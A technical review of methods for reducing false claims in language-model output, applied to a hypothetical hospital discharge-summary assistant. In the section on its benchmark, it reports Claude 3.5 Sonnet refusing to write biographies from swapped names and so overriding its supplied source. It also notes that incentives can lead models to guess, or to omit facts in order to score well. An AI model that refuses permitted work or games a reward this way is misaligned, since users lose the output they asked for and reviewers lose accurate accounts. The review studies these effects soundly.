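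With open rubrics, the safeguard improved every model's score at all four penalties (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.17. At a penalty of 0, the team changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. A developer could do that without an open rubric, so the improvement at that penalty is weaker evidence for open rubrics.

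Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1. But without the safeguard, all four models still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models give false answers because they cannot retrieve the fact and because their training rewards answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that this analysis does not separate the two causes empirically. Kalai and colleagues also accept that open rubrics are somewhat artificial, since people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question.

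### Do models act on a stated penalty?

All but one of the frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but other experiments found a much weaker response. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that they could abstain and would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. On school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 90% right averages −9.1 points per question. The type of question may explain the difference, since a model might detect a missing fact, such as an obscure date, more easily than an error in its reasoning.

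*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of the wording. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions and stated a threshold in each prompt. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the higher threshold made the models abstain less. In a separate test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right, and they still barely took the threshold into account.

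These models are much smaller than the ones hospitals would buy, but the warning applies to any supplier that presents frequent abstention as evidence of caution. The hospital should also test whether the assistant abstains on the right claims and abstains more when the stakes are higher.

A developer can apply the threshold in separate software instead of relying on the model to follow it. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". He adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers, then released an answer only if its adjusted probability exceeded the threshold.

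| Threshold | Answered, "I abstain" instruction | Right, of those | Answered, separate threshold | Right, of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The separate threshold works as a control should, since each increase produces fewer and better answers. But the adjustment to the probabilities may not carry over to different questions. When Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to a set about less familiar subjects, the system scored worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by answering nothing. The hospital would have to make the adjustment with its own graded drafts and repeat it whenever the records or the model changed.

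### Can models judge their own chances?

A threshold works only if the model, or another program, can tell likely errors from likely right answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that this ability, called discrimination, can be made good enough. They accept that many models are well calibrated on average, but think discrimination is still lacking. On realistic factual questions, it usually scores between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance.

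They simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and has a discrimination of 0.71. Cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers, leaving 36 of the 75. This loss would be about 28% at a discrimination of 0.85 and would fall below 5% only at a discrimination of 0.95 or more. They say no method has reached that level on questions that depend on knowledge.

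OpenAI responds to such doubts by arguing that it can be easier for a model to detect its limits than to answer correctly. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how confident to be. This argument is good for whole subjects that a model lacks, but weaker for single facts within a subject it mostly covers. Most of the hospital's dangerous errors would be of the second kind, such as one wrong dose listed among eight right ones. More optimistic researchers argue that models represent truth internally and that better methods will extract it. Yona and colleagues think the search for such a representation is worthwhile but doubt that a single one covers every rare fact.

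They recommend that models express doubt instead of either answering plainly or not answering. A model that would give a different dose if asked again should write "possibly 5 mg", and one that would repeat its answer should state it plainly. This is easier for the model, because its wording has to match only its own uncertainty, not the facts. They also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. The hospital should not adopt that definition, because it could lower the error count without correcting any claims. Marking a dose as uncertain in a draft can still help by showing the reviewer what to check, but someone has to establish the correct dose before the summary reaches the patient.

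### Ways to detect uncertainty

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. One answer may be "5 mg twice a day" and another "10 mg daily in two equal doses", so comparing the words is not enough. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, compares meanings. As *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes the procedure, the software samples several answers, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and adds up the probability $p_c$ of each group $c$. It then computes

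$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

$H$ is 0.61 if seven of ten equally weighted answers give 5 mg and three give 2.5 mg, and 0 if all ten agree. A long draft needs a score for each claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores a claim by generating 25 more texts and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.

Yona and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an average discrimination of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Like any comparison of repeated drafts, it misses errors that the model makes every time, and these are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that, when models answered wrongly, all the samples had the same meaning, and therefore zero entropy, 39% of the time on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% of the time on summaries of financial documents. A discharge summary is more like the financial summaries, so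 the hospital could pay for ten drafts per patient, or 20,000 a month, and find few of the errors.

Token probabilities can catch some of the errors that agreement between samples misses. When all samples agreed on a wrong answer, the model's token probabilities typically showed less certainty than for right answers on six of seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers looked more certain than the median right answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that errors that persist under rewording are harder to detect and reduce, which fits Okutomi's finding that confident errors can be stable.

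*Internal probes* are small classifiers that predict whether a model's output is wrong from its internal activations as it writes, without repeated sampling. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy without the extra samples, and others that work on long texts. Probes need access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a supplier's online service will not have. Yona and colleagues also report that probes often work poorly on material unlike their training examples.

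Schmaltz makes a much stronger claim for his own method, which he calls Similarity-Distance-Magnitude estimation. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, he writes that it can reliably separate trustworthy outputs from those that a system should reject, even when the data change. The estimate is based on how closely a new case matches training examples that the model got right, how far it lies from the training data, and how strongly the model favours its answer. The essay contains no test results and relies on his own earlier papers, so a buyer should treat this as a developer's claim until independent teams have tested the method on similar documents.

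### Training models to abstain

Because instructions have such uneven effects, several teams have put the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. They trained a separate copy of the small model Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty size and tested the copies on difficult mathematics problems. Some figures in the table are derived from the others.

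| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 93.3% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed about five wrong answers for each right answer lost, but raising it from 1 to 10 removed about seven right answers for each wrong one. Another small model, tested on logic puzzles, stopped answering altogether with a penalty of 20.

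A single model trained to take its penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to that penalty, so a supplier may need to train a separate model for each level of caution. When a model abstains, the system can also pass the question to a less cautious model, and this raised the share of right answers on the mathematics problems to 90.0%. In a hospital, passing the question to a clinician would be safer, since the least cautious model in the chain always answers.

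*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward for factual questions, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Its training method compares several answers to the same question. A reward for accuracy alone gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so the model doesn't learn to prefer one over the other. The three-way reward scores abstentions higher than wrong answers, so the model learns to prefer abstaining. When some of the answers are right, training favours those instead.

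The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that received search results with each question from a test called CRAG, were as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained for accuracy alone | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained with the three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training for accuracy alone nearly eliminated abstention, which is direct evidence for the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe, though only in small models. The three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. It did less well on MuSiQue, a harder test, where the trained model answered only 31% of the questions and got about half of those wrong.

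An older method takes the questions a model cannot answer, labels them "I don't know" and trains the model on those labels. When the same study applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B without search results, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 48.1% to 21.9%, but right answers also fell by more than half, from 30.6% to 14.5%. The three-way reward did better than relabeling on both measures, with 8.7% wrong and 24.9% right.

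A small change to the prompt can stop a model from abstaining as it was trained to. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, it answered only 1% of the questions, but when he added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. The hospital might well add such a line to shorten its summaries, so it should retest abstention whenever it changes the prompt.

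### Rewards for long texts

A discharge summary can be partly right, so one reward for the whole text gives the model little guidance. Several teams instead split the output into claims and reward factual precision, the share of claims that are correct. Used alone, this reward favours short, safe texts because it ignores omissions. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes how a model that is also rewarded for detail can fill its answer with true but irrelevant statements. The paper therefore combines factual precision, detail and relevance in its reward.

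Checking claims during training is also slow, because a method such as VeriScore can take several minutes per response and training involves a great many responses. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces online searches with a checklist of facts prepared in advance, which is used to measure recall, and a separate model that estimates whether each claim is true. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) writes a list of key points for each question and rewards the model both for covering them and for keeping to its evidence. For the hospital, such a reward would have to include the allergies and medicines on the expert's list. Otherwise the assistant could learn to avoid stating a wrong allergy by leaving out allergies altogether.

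The same danger arises when the hospital measures the result. Silently leaving out a dose the assistant is unsure of is an omission, and possibly a severe error, but if the assistant writes "apixaban, dose not found", the reviewer can look the dose up. If the assistant marked 1% of its 60,000 monthly claims this way, clinicians would have 600 gaps to fill, or about one for every three or four drafts. Some of those doses will be in the record after all, and these unnecessary gaps are the loss in helpfulness.

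Yona and colleagues recommend comparing methods at the same error rate, because a supplier can reduce errors by making its model abstain more. The hospital should therefore ask for counts of severe errors, marked gaps and unnecessary gaps from the same set of drafts. If a new assistant makes fewer severe errors but leaves twice as many gaps as the one it replaces, the reduction in errors may come only from abstaining more.

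## Holding output to its sources and to a chosen level of factual precision

Training a model to abstain changes how often it guesses. The hospital can also restrict a draft more directly, by making the assistant write only from the patient's record, by asking it for a chosen level of factual precision, or by deleting the claims most likely to be false. Each method can reduce false claims but can also make the draft leave out something the patient needs.

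### Retrieval and citation

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds passages relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes from those passages, often with a citation after each claim. The program has to find the right document and select the right passage from it, and the model has to state only what that passage supports.

| Step | How it can fail | Result in the draft | Would a check of the citations reveal it? |
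|---|---|---|---|
| Find the document | Only a scanned letter mentions the allergy, and the search program can't read it | No allergy | No, because there is no claim to check |
| Select the passage | The program returns last year's medicines list | Apixaban 2.5 mg, with a correct citation | Only if the reviewer notices the date |
| State what it supports | The record mentions an inhaler, and the model infers asthma | Asthma, citing the inhaler | Yes |

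Small failure rates at each step add up. If each step works for 99% of the allergies that reach it, about 97% of all allergies appear in the drafts. About 200 of the hospital's patients each month have an allergy, so about six drafts a month would omit an allergy. A limit of 1 draft in 1,000 allows only two a month.

He and colleagues tested small models on ASQA, a set of 948 ambiguous questions with several correct answers each. For example, France had two kings in 1830, so a question about its ruler that year has two answers. Each model received claims taken from five Wikipedia passages, and its score was the share of each question's correct answers that it gave. For 63 questions, the passages contained none of the correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.9% without the claims and 52.5% with them. Without the step that reranked the search results, the score fell to 40.4%, so more than half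 of the gain from retrieval depended on reranking.

Having a correct answer in the passages did not ensure that the model used it. On the 885 questions whose passages contained at least one correct answer, Llama scored only 56.2%, though the passages may have lacked some of the other correct answers. Context-aware decoding compares the model's token probabilities with and without the passages, and favours the tokens that the passages make more likely. It raised Llama's score on all 948 questions from 52.5% to 56.2%.

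Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations adequately support. Both matter because web search in the *HalluHard* tests removed most of the invented references but left many claims that the real sources did not support. Neither measure counts omissions, so a patient summary can score perfectly on both without mentioning the patient's penicillin allergy.

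### Keeping to a given set of claims

Models often add to their sources even when those sources are short and clear. In one example from He and colleagues, a program had confirmed only that the politician Barry Goldwater was born in Phoenix, Arizona. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to name politicians born in Phoenix using only that claim, it added Sandra Day O'Connor, who was born in El Paso.

Their benchmark for Precise Information Control tests this step by giving the model a list of claims. If $C$ is the list and $C'$ is the set of claims in the model's text, the *full setting* requires $C' = C$. The *partial setting* requires only $C' \subseteq C$, so the model may leave claims out but may not add any.

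For scoring, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the text into claims and compares them with the list. One example asks for a customer-support message about a faulty device, based on six claims. If the message makes five claims and only three of them match the list, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/6, or 1/2. Their harmonic mean is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{3}{5} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{3}{5} + \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{3/5}{11/10} = \frac{6}{11} \approx 0.55$$

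The full setting uses F1, so it penalises the three omissions as well as the two additions. The same message would score 3/5 in the partial setting, which measures only precision.

The benchmark has about 1,200 examples. Six tasks use the full setting, mostly biographies and long answers to questions, and two use the partial setting, for news summaries and answers from long documents. The team tested twelve existing models from 2024 and early 2025, along with PIC-LM, which they trained from Llama 3.1 8B.

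| Model | Full setting: F1 | Full setting: texts with no addition or omission | Partial setting: precision | Partial setting: texts with no addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.5% | 13.1% | 74.3% | 49.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 16.3% | 86.2% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 27.9% | 90.2% | 67.7% |
| PIC-LM | 91.0% | 28.0% | 93.3% | 52.9% |

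The paper's headline finding, that leading models hallucinate in over 70% of their outputs, comes from the full setting, where a text also fails if it omits a single fact. In the partial setting, GPT-4o added something in about 32% of its texts, which is high for a task that supplies all the facts. The automated grader probably inflates both figures. If it wrongly rejected 1% of claims at random, about 40% of flawless texts with 50 claims would appear to contain an error.

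The hardest task was the set of biographies with swapped names. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 94.0% with the true names to 74.6% with the false ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 83% on the other five tasks but scored 1.0% on this one because it generally refused to write false biographies. This tendency to override the source could be dangerous in a hospital. If a specialist has deliberately prescribed an unusual dose, the assistant might replace it with the usual one.

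### Training a model to add and omit less

He et al. trained PIC-LM in two stages. They first trained Llama on examples that each contained an instruction, a list of claims and a response, keeping only those in which the response closely matched the list. This raised F1 from 69.1% to 81.9%.

For the second stage, they randomly removed some claims from each list and had the model write a new response from the shortened list. The original response is better for the full list, because the new one omits claims, while the new response is better for the shortened list, because the original contains claims that are no longer on it. They then used direct preference optimization, a training method that makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely.

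To decide which lesson to use, the team measured how well each response fits the instruction $I$ without any list. A reference model computes the probability of the last $L$ tokens of the original response, $y_{\text{orig}}$, and of the new one, $y_{\text{new}}$:

$$d = \sigma\left(\frac{\log p(y_{\text{orig}} \mid I)}{L} - \frac{\log p(y_{\text{new}} \mid I)}{L}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. If $d$ is above a chosen value, the removed claims were probably important for the task, so training uses the full list and favours the original response. Otherwise it uses the shortened list and favours the new response.

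The second stage raised F1 to 91.0% and precision in the partial setting from 87.6% to 93.3%. However, the share of texts with no additions fell from 57.8% to 52.9%. The final share may be even lower, because 52.9% is meant to be the average of two tasks and the paper reports 49.3% for both. A model can therefore make fewer unsupported claims overall but also produce fewer texts without any. Because the hospital's limit applies to whole summaries, the hospital should compare systems by the share of their summaries that contain no unsupported claims.

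In a separate test on biomedical questions, PIC-LM's precision was 97.5%, compared with 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but 43% of PIC-LM's answers contained at least one unsupported claim. On ASQA, it gave 61.5% of the correct answers, compared with 52.5% for Llama. It followed instructions slightly better than Llama on average, but had difficulty keeping news summaries within 20 to 25 words.

The benchmark's lists contain no duplicates or contradictions, but a patient's record may list two doses of apixaban. Someone then has to decide which is current before the model writes from the list. He and colleagues warn that PIC-LM is more likely to repeat false or harmful content if its input contains any. If the list has the wrong dose, better training makes that dose more likely to appear in the summary.

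### Asking for a level of factual precision

A simpler approach would be to tell the model how accurate its answer must be. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, call this task Factuality-Controlled Generation. The user supplies a question $x$ and a level $c$ between 0 and 1, and the model must write an output $o_{x,c}$ whose factual precision $f$ is at least that high:

$$f(o_{x,c}) \ge c$$

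Within that constraint, the output should contain as much information as possible. At a level of 90%, a discharge summary with 30 claims could still contain three false ones, and one of them could be the dose of apixaban. For a summary of that length, only a level above 29/30, or about 97%, rules out any false claims.

The team tested Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on biographies of about 180 people, using *FActScore* to check its facts against Wikipedia. They compared the model's answers to an ordinary request, its answers when the request included an instruction such as "Output information that you deem 90% confident", and the answers of a version trained to follow such instructions.

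| Share of biographies that met the level | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

The instruction alone did not help. The slight drops amount to two or three biographies and could be chance. Gong and colleagues conclude that frontier models do not reliably respond to prompts such as "be more factual", but Mistral-7B is far from a frontier model. In the SimpleQA experiments, most frontier models abstained more when the question stated a higher threshold, so the hospital would have to test the instruction on its own model.

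The instruction is also ambiguous. It could mean that each claim should have a 90% chance of being right, but the score requires 90% of the claims in each biography to be right. A biography with 30 independent claims, each 90% likely to be right, would meet that requirement only about two times in three.

To create training data, the team had Mistral-7B write a biography and GPT-4 split it into facts. They then had Mistral-7B assess whether each fact was true, and used its probability for the word "True" as the fact's confidence score. They removed the facts with the lowest scores first, until the rest met the chosen level of factual precision as measured by *FActScore*. GPT-4 then combined the remaining facts into a paragraph. Repeating this for levels from 10% to 100% produced 3,302 training examples covering 450 people.

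In an invented example, a biography has ten facts, ranked from least to most confident, and the first, second and fifth are false. Its factual precision is 70%. To reach 80%, the program removes the first two facts, which leaves seven true facts out of eight, or 87.5%. To reach 90%, it has to remove the next three as well. The remaining five facts are all true, but the program has also removed two true facts with low confidence.

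Training increased the share of biographies that met each level, and it let the model adjust its text without a separate filter. But at the 80% level, the gain was only about five biographies, and more than four in five still failed to meet it. Every fully correct biography also meets the 80% and 90% levels, so a user who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%.

In exchange, the user gets less detail. At the same factual precision, the trained model included somewhat more facts than the model with the instruction alone, but that count includes false facts. The test also has no list of required facts, so a biography that states a single correct fact and nothing else passes at 100%, and so would a discharge summary that mentioned only the pneumonia.

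### Deleting claims below a calibrated cut-off

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents *conformal factuality*, a method that deletes doubtful claims from a finished text to give a statistical guarantee that a chosen share of outputs will be factual. The cut-off for deleting claims is based on past cases. The method builds on conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching error rates to any model's output.

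The method treats a text as correct if everything in it follows from the reference. Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, so "in Kentucky" is correct, and so is an empty answer. Removing claims makes a text less specific and therefore more likely to be correct. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect $n$ past cases with expert references, and have the model write a text for each.
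2. Split each text into claims and give each claim a confidence score, using any of the uncertainty scores described earlier.
3. Have experts identify the false claims. For each text, record the score $r_i$ of its most confident false claim, or the lowest possible score if every claim is correct.
4. Choose the share $\alpha$ of texts that may contain a false claim. Sort the recorded scores from smallest to largest, and use the one in position $k$ as the cut-off:

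$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

5. In each new text, delete every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.

The brackets in the formula mean rounding up. If 90% of texts must be correct and there are 99 past cases, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. The 100 counts the new case along with the 99 past ones. If the new case comes from the same population as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the cut-off removes all its false claims.

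*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) also gives an upper limit on coverage for conformal prediction in general, $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 91%, so the cut-off is not much stricter than necessary.

The hospital's short draft about the patient with pneumonia shows what happens to a new text. The confidence scores are invented.

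| Claim | Correct? | Confidence | Kept with a cut-off of 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient came in with pneumonia | Yes | 0.98 | Yes |
| The patient takes apixaban | Yes | 0.97 | Yes |
| The patient received doxycycline | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |
| He takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation | Yes | 0.93 | Yes |
| His apixaban dose is 2.5 mg twice a day | No | 0.80 | No |
| He needs another chest X-ray in six weeks | Yes | 0.75 | No |
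| The patient recovered | Disputed | 0.70 | No |
| The patient has asthma | No | 0.55 | No |

The filter removes both false claims, including the wrong dose, so factual precision rises from 62.5% to 100%. But it also deletes the mention of the follow-up X-ray, which leaves the draft with two of the expert's five required facts, down from three. The draft also no longer gives any dose.

In tests with GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of entirely correct outputs from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on short factual questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. The filtered outputs kept most of the original claims. The method can work, but even a 95% rate would leave 100 of the hospital's 2,000 monthly summaries with a false claim.

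The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) explains that the scores affect how much the filter deletes. If false claims often score as highly as true ones, the filter can meet its target only by deleting much of the text. Models asked to rate their confidence also tend to use the same few numbers, so the paper adds a small random amount to each rating to break ties between claims.

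The expert labels matter more, because the guarantee covers only errors that the labels identify. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the score that ranks claims from the check that decides whether they are true. A program can do both, but then the guarantee is only that the program will approve the text. If the hospital wants the guarantee to cover what its clinicians would call correct, clinicians have to label the past cases.

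Deleting claims can also break the connection between the remaining sentences. If the filter removes "He takes apixaban" but keeps "He should stop it before the colonoscopy", the patient may stop the wrong medicine. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### An average, not a promise for one patient

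The 90% is an average over similar cases, so accuracy can differ greatly between groups of patients. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 summaries are for patients with scanned paper records, and only 20% of those 100 are correct after filtering. The overall figure is still 90% if about 94% of the others are correct. To get a guarantee for the patients with scanned records, the hospital needs a separate cut-off based on about a month of their cases. Even then, the figure would not be the probability that a particular patient's summary is correct.

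The figure is also an average over the possible sets of past cases. A set of 99 cases may, by chance, contain unusually few confident errors and make the cut-off too low. With a continuous score, there is about a 6% chance that the true share of correct summaries is below 85%. Using more cases reduces this risk.

The guarantee can fail completely when new cases differ from the past ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists several possible causes, including differently worded requests and changes to the model that writes the answer or to the program that splits it into claims. After any such change, the hospital has to label new cases and choose a new cut-off.

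A strict limit can also make the filter delete most of a summary. To allow a severe false claim in at most 1 summary in 200, the hospital would set $\alpha$ to 0.005 and label only severe errors as false. It would need at least 199 past cases, and with exactly 199, the cut-off is the highest score of any severe false claim among them. If the draft for one of those cases stated a wrong dose with a confidence of 0.97, the filter would delete every claim scoring 0.97 or less, leaving only the pneumonia claim in the earlier example.

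### Weighing false claims against omissions

The methods would affect the pneumonia draft in different ways.

| Method | The wrong apixaban dose | The missing penicillin allergy | The follow-up X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add citations to the draft | A reviewer can find the error by opening the source | Still missing | Stays |
| Write from a complete and correct list, with every claim required | The list supplies 5 mg | The list supplies it | Stays |
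| Ask for 100% factual precision | Disappears if the model doubts it | Probably still missing | Disappears if the model doubts it |
| Delete claims at or below 0.80 | Disappears, leaving no dose | Still missing | Disappears |

Only the full list addresses the missing allergy, and only if someone has included the allergy. Even then, a model may omit it, as the results for the full setting show.

Deleting claims can cause more severe errors than it prevents. Suppose ten of the hospital's drafts each month contain a severe error, five with a false claim and five with an omission. A filter catches four of the five false claims but also deletes 2% of the true claims, about 1,200 a month. If one in 100 of those deletions removes a vital fact, such as an allergy or a dose, the filter creates 12 new severe omissions a month.

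| Severe errors a month | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in drafts | 5 | 1 |
| Omissions in drafts | 5 | 17 |
| Released, if reviewers catch 80% of false claims and 50% of omissions | 3.5 | 8.7 |

The filter improves factual precision but more than doubles the number of severe errors that reach patients. The calculation slightly favors the filter, because it assumes that deleting the four false claims leaves no gaps, though deleting the wrong dose would leave one.

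Better methods can reduce the conflict between precision and completeness. In one test by He and colleagues, the questions had several correct answers and the models could use only facts that another model had verified. Ministral 8B had the highest precision, 27.2%, but the lowest recall, finding only 14.0% of the correct answers. PIC-LM had much higher recall, 25.6%, with only slightly lower precision, 25.5%, although all these figures are low.

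*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) uses conformal methods to protect against omissions as well. The hospital could give every fact in a record an importance score and have clinicians mark the facts that a summary must contain. For each of 99 past patients, it would record the lowest score of any required fact. If it then kept every fact that scored at least as high as the 10th lowest of these 99 scores, it would select all the required facts for about 90% of similar patients. But when a fact is both important and doubtful, this rule would keep it while the rule for removing doubtful facts would delete it.

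For such facts, the hospital should mark the claim instead of deleting it. The draft could say "apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day: check dose", with a link to the entry in the record. In the example above, the filter would mark the 1,204 claims it now deletes each month, or about three for every five drafts. Reviewers would have more to check, but they would notice a marked dose much more easily than a missing one.

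For allergies and medicines, a simple program could avoid much of the problem by copying the entries straight from the record into the summary. He and colleagues used a similar procedure, pasting claims together, as a deliberately poor baseline. It scored perfectly for content but only 2.01 out of 5 for following instructions, because the result was not a proper biography or answer. A medicines list does not need to be good prose, though. The hospital would still have to keep the record correct and up to date, but the model could no longer change or omit entries.

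## Controlling the form, scope and behaviour of output

Even if a program copies the medicines list from the record, the model still writes the rest of the summary. Constrained decoding and checks in ordinary code can completely rule out some outputs in that text. Instructions and adjustments to the model's internal activations only make unwanted outputs less likely, but they can influence qualities that code cannot define, such as tone.

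### Blocking tokens that break the format

*Constrained decoding* prevents the model from producing text that breaks a fixed format. The format is usually a schema, which lists the fields of a record and the kind of value each may hold. A schema for medicines might require a drug name, a number for the dose and a unit from a short list. The correct record for the patient with pneumonia would be:

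```
{"drug": "apixaban", "dose": 5, "unit": "mg"}
```

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the procedure. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and picks from the rest:

$$p_C(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\;\mathbb{1}[\,x_i \text{ is allowed}\,]}{Z_i}$$

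$Z_i$ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In an invented example, the model has just written the name of the dose field, and each possible value is a single token.

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 30% | 37.5% |
| "unknown" | 15% | 0% |
| "five" | 5% | 0% |

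The wrong dose is still the model's most likely output, and a record that contains it is valid under the schema. Blocking "unknown" also forces the model to guess when it might have abstained, so the schema should allow "not found in record" as a value.

A narrower schema can rule out more errors. If it allows only the doses in which apixaban is sold, the model cannot write 25 mg, but it can still write 2.5 mg when the patient's recorded dose is 5 mg. The schema could allow only the recorded dose, but then a program could copy the dose without the model.

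### Valid records with wrong values

In principle, constrained decoding makes every output comply with the schema, provided the software supports all the schema's features. In a January 2025 study, Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding systems on thousands of real schemas. On a hard set from the code-sharing site GitHub, OpenAI's system accepted only 9% of the schemas, but its output complied with every schema it accepted. Guidance, an open-source system, accepted 60% and produced valid output for 41%. A small model with no constraint produced valid output for 13%. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) measured compliance of 98.8% for GPT-5.6 and 98.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their suppliers' structured-output modes. At 98.8%, about 24 of the hospital's 2,000 drafts a month would break the schema, but software would detect them all and could request new ones.

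Valid records are harder to produce when the output is long. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on company filings with a schema of 369 fields, and none produced a valid record. Research papers needed only 16 kinds of field, but their lists of more than 100 references made the output very long, and only 39% of the records were valid. The hospital should therefore request a long record section by section.

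In structured output, errors in the values are much more common than errors in the format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from supplied texts. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. Fewer than a fifth of the values were wrong in substance, because the strict scoring counted "United States" instead of "American" as an error. Still, a program that checked only the schema would have accepted almost all of the wrong values. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on clinical text and reported a best F1 of 80.3%, even though software removed or corrected entries that did not fit the schema.

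*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes an error much like a wrong dose. Asked for a 30-minute meeting, a small model under a strict schema produced a calendar entry with the right person, date, time and topic but a length of 180 minutes. Calendar software would accept this entry. When the prompt only requested the format, 91.5% of the model's 200 entries were correct, compared with 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Every entry was valid in both cases, and almost all the additional errors were wrong durations.

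### Does the format itself cause errors?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking invalid tokens cannot by itself make a correct answer less likely. If the schema allows the correct answer $Y^*$, its probability under the constraint is

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_i Z_i} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_i$ is greater than 1. In the dose example, the probability of the right dose rose from 30% to 37.5%. The proof holds the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed. Under matched prompts and formats, the team's experiments on open models of up to 27 billion parameters mostly showed equal or better accuracy with the constraint. The most consistent gains came from ruling out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters in a puzzle whose answer always has four.

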